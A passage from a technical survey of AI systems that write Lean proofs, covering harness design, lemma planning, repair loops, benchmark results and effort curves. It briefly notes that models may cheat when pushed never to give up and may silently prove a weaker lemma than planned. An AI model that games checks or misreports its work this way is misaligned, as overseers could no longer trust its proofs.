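Liu and colleagues tested the system on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, with internet search switched off. The agent solved four problems without the informal prover and eleven with it. On the remaining problem, A5, the agent kept getting stuck on one lemma until Liu and colleagues gave that lemma to a separate agent, with hints from GPT-5.2. This brought the total to twelve, the same as Axiom Math's closed system, AxiomProver, and two more than Harmonic's Aristotle.

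Twelve problems are a small sample, and the informal prover also adds compute, but a gain of seven problems is hard to explain by luck. It suggests that the agent's main difficulty was finding the argument, and that it could usually write the Lean once it had one. Requena and colleagues' model had a somewhat different task because it could search the web for proof strategies, and published solutions exist for old Putnam problems. An outside model is therefore likely to be most useful for new mathematics, such as a theorem about debate. It would probably help less with the file checker, where the argument is fairly obvious and most of the work is in the details.

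Each problem had a budget of about $50, except for B6, which had about $300, and A5, which had about $1,000. That adds up to roughly $1,800 for the whole competition, though Liu and colleagues describe the amounts as a guide to relative effort rather than exact accounts. The time per problem ranged from 30 minutes to 34 hours for A5, whose proof is 3,263 lines long. (The agent worked on one thing at a time, so a parallel version might be faster.)

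Liu and colleagues also let the model ask a "discussion partner", another language model, for ideas when it was stuck. They didn't test the system without this tool, so its effect is unclear. On problem B4, an informal prover that revised its proof in response to criticism led to a Lean proof after five rounds, while ten independent informal proofs led to none. Repair has the same advantage in Lean, but a model checks the informal proof and may be wrong.

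In a separate project, two of the humans worked with the agent to formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of bounds on integrals. They produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent work. The agent found that one lemma was false in dimension zero and added a condition to make it true. Such repairs are very helpful in a model's own lemmas, but adding a condition to the main theorem could exclude the case the user cares about. This is another reason to freeze the approved statement.

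### Training retrieval and repair into a model

The models in the two harnesses above were not specially trained to use them. The OProver team thinks this wastes an opportunity, because a prover trained only on finished proofs has never had to respond to an error message, so they trained their model on the same loop it uses later.

They first trained a general model further on 65 billion tokens of Lean, code and mathematics, then repeated a cycle. In each cycle, the model tried to prove a large set of theorems, while the harness retrieved verified proofs of similar theorems and returned Lean's errors after every failure. New verified proofs went into the retrieval store. Each round of repair became a training example containing the failed attempt, its errors, the retrieved proofs and the next attempt. Finally, the model trained on theorems that it proved only some of the time, with a reward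 for every attempt that Lean accepted. Over three cycles, the 8-billion-parameter version's score on miniF2F rose from 79.5% to 91.8%.

Li and colleagues started from existing provers. For problems on which a prover had produced both a wrong and a right proof, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning that leads from the wrong proof to the right one, and trained the prover on the result. They then had the prover repair its own failed proofs and trained it on the successful repairs. The finished model can start a new proof or return to any earlier failed attempt at the problem, and a second trained model estimates which choice is most promising.

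With 256 attempts per problem, this raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved by the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 from 41 to 110 out of 660. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same prover on about twice as many examples of proofs written in one go, and it solved only 44, so extra training data alone doesn't explain the gain. On miniF2F, where the original prover already solved 84.4% of problems with 64 attempts, the score rose only to 86.9%.

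### When a specialised prover is worth having

General-purpose models now do much better than the small specialised provers. The table shows results that Requena and colleagues collected, with the number of attempts in brackets. FATE covers abstract algebra at three difficulty levels (M, H and X), and LeanCat covers category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
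|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.1% (1,024) | 62.7% (64) | 3.0% (64) | 0% (64) | 9.0% (32) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0% (184) | 48.7% (64) | 2.0% (64) | 0% (64) | 5.0% (32) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | no result | 80.0% | 33.0% | no result |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the basic loop | 54.7% | 98.0% | 66.0% | 24.0% | 59.0% |

The first two systems do especially badly outside competition mathematics. Their training is a likely reason, since collections of formal problems are heavily weighted towards school mathematics. For example, 76% of the statements in OProver's collection are at high-school level or below. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training, because the harnesses also differ. Without the loop, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 12% of LeanCat in four attempts.

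Large-scale training for Lean can still improve results. ByteDance trained its specialised system, Seed-Prover 1.5, to use Lean and its tools over many rounds, and it beats Claude Opus 4.5 in the basic loop wherever both have a result. It also has a budget of ten days on an H20, a data-centre processor, for each problem. Most people who want a proof can't train or run such a system.

Without any repair rounds, the 8-billion-parameter version of OProver solved 5.7% of PutnamBench in 32 attempts, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model more than 80 times its size. Anyone who can't send confidential code to an outside company, or who needs millions of cheap attempts at fairly easy lemmas, may therefore prefer to run a small prover on their own machines. They can also use it in a harness where a general-purpose model does the planning.

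The main practical problem is that Lean and Mathlib change constantly. Li and colleagues trained with Lean 4.15, Requena and colleagues' prompt specifies 4.24, and Liu and colleagues' library search supports 4.26. Between versions, developers rename lemmas, move files and change how tactics behave. A specialised prover has learned the old names from millions of examples, so it may write proofs that would have compiled a year ago but no longer do. Entries in OProver's store of 6.86 million verified proofs may also stop working.

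To update such a prover, its developers have to recheck the training data against the new version of Lean, repair what fails and retrain the model. A user can instead stay on the old version, which works for a standalone theorem but not for a project that has already upgraded. General-purpose models also use outdated names, as the Gemini results show, but the owner of a harness can update the search index in an afternoon and replace the model whenever a better one comes out.

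### From theorems to programs

The same loop works for proofs about programs. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, an early version of Sosso and colleagues' CLEVER audit, reports preliminary tests on the sound parts of CLEVER and VERINA. Agents based on Claude Code solved nearly all the tasks, Aristotle came close, and specialised models that write whole proofs did much worse.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had Lean tools, library search and written advice on Lean. It had to write a program for each of CLEVER's reference specifications and then prove the program correct, with one attempt and up to an hour per task. It succeeded on 104 of the 161 tasks. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, in similar harnesses, succeeded on 105 and 77. The best result in the original 2025 evaluation, which used older models and a ten-minute limit, was 14.

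Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. On the 78 exercises with no known error in the specification or other supplied material, Claude succeeded on 70, GPT-5.4 on 72 and Kimi on 53. Specialised training may also help models prove programs correct. Sosso and colleagues cite Goedel-Code-Prover, which proved 54.0% of the CLEVER programs it received, while general-purpose reasoning models in the same setting reached at most 23.6%. This is further evidence that general-purpose models depend heavily on their harness.

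The harness allowed agents to expose faulty specifications by letting them report that a task was impossible, provided that they gave a rigorous argument or a counterexample. In the runs against the reference specifications, Claude made 48 such reports and attributed 42 of them to a faulty specification. The final audit lists the exercises in all 42 cases as faulty.

Requena and colleagues' prompt does the opposite. It tells the model never to give up and adds, "You can prove everything that will be given to you." This may make a model more persistent, but if the theorem is false, persistence only uses up the budget or encourages cheating. As with the lemmas about the file checker, it is better to let the model try to prove the negation too.

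Failed proofs also exposed errors in the programs. Lean normally requires every function to finish, and a common way to meet this requirement is to give the function a counter that limits its steps. In a few cases, the model chose a counter that was too small for some inputs. Such a program can pass every test on short inputs, but the proof fails.

CLEVER's exercises are short and mostly use standard concepts such as lists and whole numbers. A real project has its own definitions, which no model has seen in training and no search of Mathlib will find. This is probably partly why success rates on SorryDB's live projects are far below the roughly 90% on CLEVER's sound exercises, although the models and the difficulty of the proofs also differ.

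Conversions between number types can cause trouble even when the mathematics is easy. In the Brascamp–Lieb project, the agent once failed completely because one part of the proof used real numbers and another used Mathlib's separate type for non-negative real numbers. It succeeded after the humans changed the plan to do the conversion earlier.

The file checker has the same problem on a small scale. Its specification depends on `norm`, which the owner wrote herself, so Mathlib has no lemmas about it. The harness should put the definitions of `norm` and `step` in the prompt and let the model search the project's own files. Even then, the model has to prove basic facts about `norm`, such as that the list it returns never contains "..", before it can prove anything about `allows`.

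## Planning long proofs and dividing them into lemmas

Each basic fact about `norm` is small, but a proof about a whole program can need dozens of them. A model that writes the proof in one go has to get them all right.

### The arithmetic of a long proof

Suppose that a proof consists of 20 lemmas and that the model has an 80% chance of proving each one. One attempt at the whole proof then succeeds with probability

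0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. Now suppose that the model may try each lemma up to five times, and the harness keeps the first proof that Lean accepts. The model fails on a lemma only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The chance of proving all 20 is

(1 − 0.2⁵)²⁰ ≈ 0.994,

or about 99.4%. On average, this takes about 25 lemma proofs. To have the same chance with whole attempts, the model would need a budget of about 436 of them, which comes to more than 8,700 lemma proofs.

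The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real lemmas vary in difficulty. If the model has only a 5% chance of proving one of the 20 lemmas on each attempt, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 23% of the time, so the whole proof has at most that chance of success. The model would need 45 attempts at that lemma for a 90% chance of proving it. If the 80% success rate is an average over 16 lemmas that the model always proves and four that it never proves, more attempts don't help.

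Attempts to repair the same failed proof are not independent either. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) took ten failed proofs of one theorem and had a model try to repair each one in five separate runs of up to 32 rounds. The model usually repaired some of the proofs within a few rounds, but it rarely succeeded on two of the others.

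The calculation also assumes that every lemma is true and that the lemmas together imply the theorem. If one lemma is false, the chance of success is zero however large the budget. If the lemmas don't imply the theorem, the model can prove all 20 without proving it.

In one respect, the arithmetic understates how well whole attempts can do, because a model that sees Lean's errors can keep the parts that worked. But this gets harder as the proof grows. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) cites earlier findings that models recall less from long inputs and follow instructions less reliably when given many. A long proof attempt accumulates a long history of errors, and throughout it the model has to keep following instructions not to change the theorem, add axioms or weaken hypotheses.

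Knowing the mathematical argument isn't enough to overcome this. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct informal proofs of 60 olympiad-style problems and asked it to translate them into Lean. In 128 attempts per problem, it succeeded on 20.0% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half, the same rates as without the informal proofs. An informal prover helped Numina-Lean-Agent a great deal on the Putnam problems, but that agent could work on the Lean version piece by piece.

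### From an informal proof to a formal outline

The usual procedure starts with an informal proof. For example, suppose we want to prove that the list returned by `norm` never contains "..". The list starts empty. Each name in the path either leaves the list unchanged, removes its last entry or adds a name other than "..". None of these steps adds "..", so the final list doesn't contain it.

The model then turns this argument into a formal outline, with a `sorry` for each lemma:

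```
lemma step_clean (kept : List String) (name : String)
    (h : ".." ∉ kept) : ".." ∉ step kept name := by sorry

lemma fold_clean (names : List String) :
    ∀ kept : List String, ".." ∉ kept →
      ".." ∉ names.foldl step kept := by sorry

theorem norm_clean (p : String) : ".." ∉ norm p := by
  exact fold_clean (p.splitOn "/") [] (by simp)
```

The lemma `step_clean` covers a single name, and `fold_clean` covers a whole list of names. The theorem applies `fold_clean` to the names in the path, starting from the empty list. The theorem's own proof contains no `sorry`, so if Lean accepts the outline, the lemmas are enough to prove it. If they weren't, Lean would report an error in the last line.

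Lean doesn't check at this stage whether the lemmas are true. If the model had left out the hypothesis `h` in `step_clean`, the outline would still compile, but the lemma would be false. When the list already contains ".." and the next name is "a", the new list still contains "..". Running `step` on a few short lists would expose the mistake in seconds. For lemmas that a computer can't evaluate, the model can try to prove the negation.

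The harness can now send each lemma to the model separately, with its own budget. A proof of `step_clean` splits into cases on the name, and a proof of `fold_clean` uses induction on the list of names. The second proof needs the statement of `step_clean` but not its proof, so the model can work on both at once.

If a lemma is hard to prove, the plan may need to change. For example, the model might have stated `fold_clean` only for an empty starting list. That version is true, but a direct induction fails. After the first name, the list may no longer be empty, so the induction hypothesis doesn't apply to the remaining names. The more general version above is easier to prove because its induction hypothesis covers any starting list without "..".

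When every lemma has a proof, the harness puts the proofs into the outline, compiles the whole file, and confirms that the theorem is unchanged and that no `sorry` or extra axiom remains.

### Sharing lemmas between plans

LEAP, the system that Kung and colleagues built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, automates this procedure. It first tries to prove a goal directly. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it. If that fails, the model writes a plan with new lemmas and turns it into an outline that Lean checks. In a second call, the model reviews whether the lemmas make the problem easier. If they do, each lemma becomes a goal and the process repeats.

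LEAP stores the goals and plans in a graph. To prove a goal, it needs only one plan to succeed, and a plan succeeds when every lemma in it has been proved. Plans that use the same lemma share one entry in the graph, so LEAP has to prove that lemma only once. It rejects any plan that would make a lemma depend on itself. The model can also add lemmas that the current plan doesn't need but that might be useful later.

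Kung and colleagues tested several versions on their 60 problems:

| Set-up with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easier 30 problems | Harder 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt with up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | not reported |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP with shared lemmas | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The set-ups use different amounts of compute, so the division into lemmas may not explain the whole rise from 36.6% to 73.3%. Sharing lemmas led to eight more solved problems out of 60, which is encouraging but could partly be due to chance.

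Comparisons with other systems also need care. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 43.3% of the easier problems, but its harness was designed for Claude Code. In its usual configuration, with Claude Opus 4.5 and help from Gemini, it solved 76.7%. LEAP solved 90.0% with the same pair of models, though only in a single brief evaluation. That is a difference of four problems, much smaller than the gap between the two systems when both use Gemini alone.

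LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem but only two of the 14 geometry problems. Geometry is hard to formalize in Lean without special libraries, and dividing a proof into lemmas helps little if every lemma is awkward to state. In subjects that suit Lean, the method can handle long arguments. For example, LEAP formalized part of the solution to a problem of Donald Knuth's about cycles in a graph, turning roughly 20 pages of informal proof into more than 5,000 lines of Lean.

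### Building up a library of lemmas

LEAP's graph covers a single theorem. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to carry lemmas over from one theorem to the next. It alternates between two stages. In the "wake" stage, it tries to prove training problems and divides the hard ones into smaller theorems. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar theorems, has a model propose a more general lemma for each group, and adds the lemmas it can prove to a library. It also discards duplicates and the lemmas it uses least, so the library stays below 100 entries and fits into the prompt.

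For each field, DreamProver learned from 100 problems. Zhang and colleagues then compared it with Hilbert, which also divides theorems into lemmas but doesn't save them for later theorems. Both systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On six test sets in number theory, combinatorics and inequalities, DreamProver solved 181 of 303 problems and Hilbert solved 136. The largest relative gain was on number theory problems from PutnamBench, where DreamProver solved 19 of 66 and Hilbert solved 8. Zhang and colleagues also report that DreamProver's proofs were 50% shorter and used 48% fewer tokens.

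Lego-Prover, an earlier system, also had a growing library, but a later analysis found no clear evidence that it reused lemmas effectively or did better at equal compute. Building a library is also worth the effort only if many theorems will use it. A verification project is a good candidate because most of its theorems concern the same definitions. Once proved, `norm_clean` should go into the project's library so that later proofs about the file checker can use it.

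### Revising the plan when a lemma resists

Li, Zhu and Ren designed MerLean-Prover around a proof plan kept in a file outside the prompt. The plan lists every statement, with a proof sketch, the statements it depends on, and whether it has a proof. The harness gives each call to the model one of three roles. A planning agent can edit the plan. A Lean agent writes and repairs the proof of one statement at a time. A check agent can't edit anything and answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true, whether it needs splitting, or whether the finished Lean code still proves what the plan specifies.

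One of their examples is a classical theorem of Burnside's about groups of permutations. The first plan had six statements, the theorem and five lemmas, and the Lean agent soon proved four of the lemmas. Its code for the other lemma compiled, but a check showed that it proved a weaker statement than planned. The planning agent rewrote that lemma and added another, then split the new one when the Lean agent couldn't prove it within its budget. As the plan grew to 12, 21 and finally 32 statements, a check also revealed that one lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The plan then stopped changing, and the Lean agent proved the remaining statements from the bottom up.

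MerLean-Prover, running Claude Opus 4.7, proved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of PhD qualifying exams. OpenGauss, the best previous open-source system, proved 8. One of MerLean-Prover's proofs took 4 hours and 40 minutes, longer than the benchmark's four-hour limit, so the fair comparison is 9 to 8. Li, Zhu and Ren, who built MerLean-Prover, took the other systems' scores from the benchmark's makers instead of rerunning the systems. On the four theorems for which both costs are known, MerLean-Prover spent $213 and OpenGauss spent $56.

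The results are at least repeatable. Li, Zhu and Ren ran the system eight more times on each of four of the theorems it had already proved, and all 32 runs succeeded.

They also tried smaller models on those four theorems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved all four. On one of the harder ones, it cost $32 and took five hours, compared with $127 and two hours for Opus. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved only the two easiest within a limit of 12 hours. On one of these, its plan had nine statements, compared with three for Opus, and the proof took more than four and a half hours and cost $26. Opus finished the same theorem in 16 minutes for $14. Bad planning can therefore make a proof cost more even when the model is cheaper to run. An untested alternative is to have the stronger model plan and the cheaper one prove the simpler lemmas.

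### When a simple loop does better

Many earlier provers used tree search, which keeps several partial proofs and decides at each step which one to extend. AlphaProof, for example, decides with the help of a trained network that scores the partial proofs. In his MIT thesis, Yao had a language model decide instead. A parent agent proposes up to four strategies and assigns each to a subagent, which can call the model up to five times and then reports what it tried and what blocked it. The parent can adopt one of the partial proofs as a new starting point or go back to an earlier one. Yao hoped this would prevent anchoring, where a model sticks to its first strategy even though a better one exists.

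The tree search did considerably worse than the plain loop. With a limit of 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the program specifications in the loop and 67.8% with tree search. GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0% in the loop and 49.6% with tree search. The gap was widest on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, where GPT-5.4 solved 87.1% in the loop and 32.3% with tree search, using about 139,000 tokens per task either way.

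A likely reason is that the search interrupted the model too often. In the plain loop, GPT-5.4 solved 34 of those 62 tasks only after its twentieth call, and a subagent with five calls can't work on a proof for that long. Yao's second design lets the parent continue a subagent's entire conversation instead of only its partial proof. This design solved more tasks of medium difficulty than the plain loop, with fewer tokens, but the loop did better on the hardest tasks.

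*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), another MIT thesis, reports more success with dividing tasks. Tan's harness splits a task into smaller goals, revises failed proofs and cuts off attempts that aren't making progress. On a pilot set of verified-programming tasks, it raised the success rate from 46.2% with direct repair to 69.2%, using the same model. These percentages match 6 and 9 tasks out of 13, so the set may have been very small. On VERINA, dividing whole tasks and revising the proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. But results were weak on Dalek-Bench, which Tan built from a real project to verify a cryptography library. He concludes that the harness needs better ways to measure progress and to choose tools for each task.

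Dividing a proof into lemmas can also waste effort on problems that are short enough to prove in a single attempt. In the DreamProver comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32 separate attempts solved 33 and 15 problems in two of the inequality sets, while Hilbert with the same model solved 31 and 13.

These results are compatible with LEAP's success. Yao's tasks are mostly short programs whose proofs fit into one conversation, and LEAP also tries a direct proof before dividing a problem. So it makes sense to start with the plain loop and switch to a plan when the loop stops making progress. It is hard to tell when that has happened. Giving up on the large-number tasks after 20 calls would have missed more than half of the eventual solutions.

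### Pairing two models

Liu, Yu and He propose a way to decide when to stop repairing a proof and start again. Their harness asks both GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised prover, for a complete proof. GPT-5-mini makes better use of a project's own definitions, but the specialised prover writes invalid Lean less often. If both proofs fail, GPT-5-mini compares them, along with the errors Lean reports, and picks the more promising one.

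GPT-5-mini then proposes repairs, but a repair replaces the current proof only if it wins another comparison. This keeps a bad revision from replacing a nearly correct proof. If a quarter of the maximum number of repairs are rejected in a row, the harness gets new proofs from both models and continues from the better one. For example, a harness that allows 20 repairs starts again after five consecutive rejections.

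On theorems from seven real Lean projects, this method's success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the two models' average with 32 separate attempts each, and it used 21.9% fewer model calls. That baseline is fairly weak, since pooling the two models' attempts already beat either model alone. But on every project, the method also did better than an agent that had access to the same models and chose when to repair and when to start again. Liu, Yu and He conclude that a fixed schedule is more reliable than leaving these choices to a model.

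The harness works on complete proofs and doesn't divide them, so in a larger plan it would be the method for proving each lemma. It seems especially suited to lemmas like `step_clean`, which are short but depend on a project's own definitions.

### How plans fail

Repeated attempts to prove a false lemma typically get stuck at the same goal, even when they use different tactics. Often that goal is plainly impossible, such as showing that ".." isn't in a list that contains it. The harness should then stop trying to prove the lemma and have the model look for a counterexample. The usual repair is to add a hypothesis to the lemma. Every proof that uses the lemma then has to establish the new hypothesis too, so the harness should mark those proofs as unfinished, as MerLean-Prover does.

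A lemma can also be as hard as the theorem. Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer from LEAP and ran it on A5, the hardest Putnam problem of 2025. It failed in all eight runs, although the full system had found a proof within two. In one failed run, the model expanded the definitions in a goal and later reversed the expansion, producing a lemma identical to the goal two levels above. It then repeated the same steps until the budget ran out. In the logs, the plan gets deeper while the lowest-level lemmas remain unproved and the same statement reappears under different names. A program can catch exact copies by comparing each new lemma with the goals above it. Catching a reworded copy requires a reviewer to judge whether the lemma is easier than the goal it came from.

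Sometimes the lemmas are fine but the formal model is awkward to prove things about. One user of Aristotle had put theorems in a mutual block, a Lean feature that allows theorems to use each other in their proofs. This made the proof needlessly difficult, as the user later realised, but Aristotle didn't restructure the theorems and spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless attempt. One sign of this problem is that proofs of unrelated lemmas keep getting stuck on the same kind of bookkeeping, such as conversions between number types.

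The file checker has a mild form of this problem. `step` adds and removes names at the end of a list, but Lean builds lists from the front, so proofs about the last entry take extra work. A version of `norm` that keeps the newest name at the front would be easier to handle. But the owner has already approved `norm` as part of the specification, so nobody should change it to suit the proof. The model can instead define the convenient version separately, prove that the two always agree, and use the new one in the lemmas. Lean checks that proof, so the owner doesn't have to trust the new definition.

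A plan that keeps growing is another warning sign. On one FormalQualBench theorem, MerLean-Prover's plans averaged about 16 statements, and its eight repeat runs each took 3.3 to 4.4 hours. In a separate run, the plan grew to 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. Li, Zhu and Ren suspect that the system had picked a route for which Mathlib has few useful lemmas. Four average runs would have taken less time in total, so a harness should probably start again with a new plan once the current one reaches two or three times its expected size.

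Over a long run, the model can also lose track of the plan. It may prove the same lemma twice, return to an approach it rejected hours earlier, or prove something weaker than planned without reporting the change, as in the Burnside example. Lean accepts the weaker lemma because it is still a valid theorem, so the problem may not appear until another proof needs the missing part. Keeping the plan in a file helps, as long as the harness updates the file after every step and compares each finished lemma with the statement recorded there. Like the notebook in the basic loop, the file should also record which approaches failed.

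## Measuring what extra elicitation effort buys

Suppose the owner of the file checker gives a model ten lemmas about `norm`, with a limit of $20 for each. The model proves six of them, at costs of $1, $2, $2, $4, $9 and $15, and reaches the limit on the other four. She could raise the limit, improve the harness or give up on those four. To decide, she needs an effort curve, a graph of how the success rate rises with resources such as money, attempts or help.

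### Drawing the curve

One run is enough for a first curve. For any limit B below $20, she counts the lemmas that the model proved for B or less, and charges the full B for each of the others, because failed attempts cost money too. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, use this method to compare harnesses. With the invented costs above, it gives:

| Limit per lemma | Lemmas proved | Total cost | Cost per proved lemma |
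|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4 | $39 | $9.75 |
| $10 | 5 | $68 | $13.60 |
| $20 | 6 | $113 | $18.83 |

Raising the limit from $10 to $20 cost another $45 and produced one more proof, so the last column understates the cost of that proof.

The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower spending limit. As *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) points out, many harnesses show the model its remaining budget, and it may behave differently with $5 than with $20.

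To learn what caused a gain, the owner has to change one thing and keep the tasks, the model and the rest of the set-up fixed. To test hints, she could run the same ten lemmas with no hint, with a one-sentence hint and with a full informal proof, and count the time spent writing the hints as part of the effort.

Sometimes several limits change together. *ProofEvolve* (2026) describes a test on 485 problems in which the limits on model calls, Lean calls, tokens and time all go from a quarter of their normal values to double. Such a curve shows what a bigger budget buys overall, but not which limit was holding the model back. The *OProver* team divides a total budget B between R rounds of repair and k samples per round, and plots the best split for each B:

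BestPass(B) = the highest success rate Pass(R, k) for which R × k = B.

Each doubling of B helped less than the one before. The curve slightly overstates performance on a new problem, because the best split isn't known in advance.

### Estimating pass@k

Researchers have usually measured effort in attempts. Suppose that a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so

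pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 4 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 60/64, or 6.25%. For k = 16, most of the factors cancel:

1 − C(60, 16) / C(64, 16) = 1 − (48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61) ≈ 0.69.

A model that fails 15 times out of 16 still has about a 69% chance of producing a proof in 16 attempts. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 64% here and underestimates the chance on average. For a whole benchmark, testers should apply the full formula to each problem and then average the results, because problems differ in difficulty.

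If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, which can be misleading. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row about 7% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 64 attempts at each of the 100 problems in FATE-X, the hardest of their three algebra benchmarks, and none solved a single problem. The models wrote whole proofs without feedback from Lean. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 90 of the 100 problems in Moalla and colleagues' harness.

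Attempts also vary widely in size. Moalla and colleagues note that a single attempt can include 16 revisions of the proof plan in Goedel-Architect and 50 rounds in Requena and colleagues' basic loop, yet both papers report the result as pass@1. Counting tokens only partly solves this, because a token the model writes can cost a hundred times as much as one it rereads from a cache. Money is usually the fairest unit, if the report also gives the prices.

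### Usable and misleading results

The 69% is useful for proofs because Lean can identify the successful attempt. Suppose 4 out of 64 draft specifications are right. Sixteen drafts still have a 69% chance of including a right one, but an owner who picks one at random has a 6.25% chance of getting it right, the same as with a single draft. Tests that keep every right draft and reject nine out of ten wrong ones would leave her, on average, with one right draft and 1.5 wrong ones, and she would have to choose between them by reading. After the first few drafts, better tests therefore help more than additional drafts.

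A finished result is usable only if the specification is right and the model proves it. The chance of this is

usable yield = P(specification right) × P(proved, given that it is right).

The same process also produces proofs that look just as good but are about the wrong specification:

misleading yield = P(specification wrong) × P(proved, given that it is wrong).

The next table shows how they behave if right and wrong specifications are equally easy to prove. The figures are arithmetic, not data.

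| Specifications right | Proof attempts that succeed | Usable yield | Misleading yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% | 4% |

Better proving, in the second row, raises both usable and misleading results by 25 percentage points, so half of all finished proofs still prove the wrong statement. Better specifications, in the third row, add fewer usable results but nearly eliminate the misleading ones. An effort curve that counts only accepted proofs would make the second row look better than the third.

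Sosso and colleagues' audit of CLEVER allows a rough estimate of usable and misleading yields from real runs. Of the 161 exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 produced proofs for 70 sound ones, a usable yield of 43%, and for 34 faulty ones, a misleading yield of 21%.

In collections of research problems, incorrect formal statements may be easier to settle than correct ones, as Adamczewski expects. Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because the statement lacked a hypothesis. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of its system's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős proved only trivial versions, because the formal statements contained mistakes. If incorrect statements are easier, a model will settle them with little effort, and misleading results will be most common among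 the proofs that took the least effort. A proof that takes surprisingly little effort is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

### Effort curves from 2025 and 2026

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes three effort settings for ByteDance's first Seed-Prover, from July 2025. In the light setting, the model writes 8 to 16 proofs and revises each up to 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages, which takes an hour or two. The medium setting adds a similar series of attempts for each difficult lemma the model has failed to prove. In the heavy setting, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures that might help. It spends days trying to prove or disprove them, then uses several hundred of the best as lemmas.

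Seed-Prover's light setting solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems, and running the medium setting on the rest raised the total to 331. The medium setting used about 18 days of H20 GPU time per problem. Since the two settings differ in method as well as budget, the extra compute doesn't explain the whole gain. On one olympiad problem, for example, revising proofs made a large difference. Seed-Prover solved it in the light setting, which involves at most 256 proofs, but needed 8,192 attempts without revisions.

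Seed-Prover 1.5 followed in December 2025. With a light budget, its trained model alone solved 359 of 660 problems, more than the older system solved at its medium setting, and it used much less compute. When Chen, Chen and colleagues gave the full system wider and deeper searches, each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of solved problems. The system solved most problems within the first few hours but was still finding new proofs in the 53rd hour.

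For 2026, Moalla and colleagues provide curves in which the harness stays the same and only the budget or the model changes. These results are for 100 research conjectures with known solutions:

| Model | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

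Spending about 16 times as much on DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 14 more solutions. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol cut the cost of reaching the same score by almost two thirds, so it may be worth waiting for the next model before spending heavily on the current one.

Adamczewski found a similar pattern with open problems. He gave three models $50 for each of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, and the success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, settling 147 of them (30%). On a random subset of 100, with $200 for each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. On Adamczewski's trend, quadrupling the budget adds about 6 points (10 × log₁₀ 4), so the rest of the 14-point difference presumably comes from the newer model and the smaller sample. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate harness improved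 the results on the subset.

A budget can pay for one long attempt or several shorter ones. On five open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching that rate with groups of three shorter attempts cost $202, although repetition reached higher success rates at larger budgets. The choice of problems slightly favours long attempts, because the comparison covers only problems that each of three systems had solved at least once. It leaves out a sixth problem on which all 16 attempts in this harness failed.

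Lean checked the proofs in all these tests, but the formal statements received different amounts of review. Human experts translated the 2025 olympiad problems into Lean for Seed-Prover. An AI agent wrote the statements about integer sequences, and people reviewed the 44 that an earlier system had settled. Adamczewski used the collection without further review and thinks some of the statements are probably wrong. His figure of 147 is therefore the number of proofs Lean accepted, and the number of conjectures settled as intended may be lower.

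### FrontierMath Erdős and its two totals

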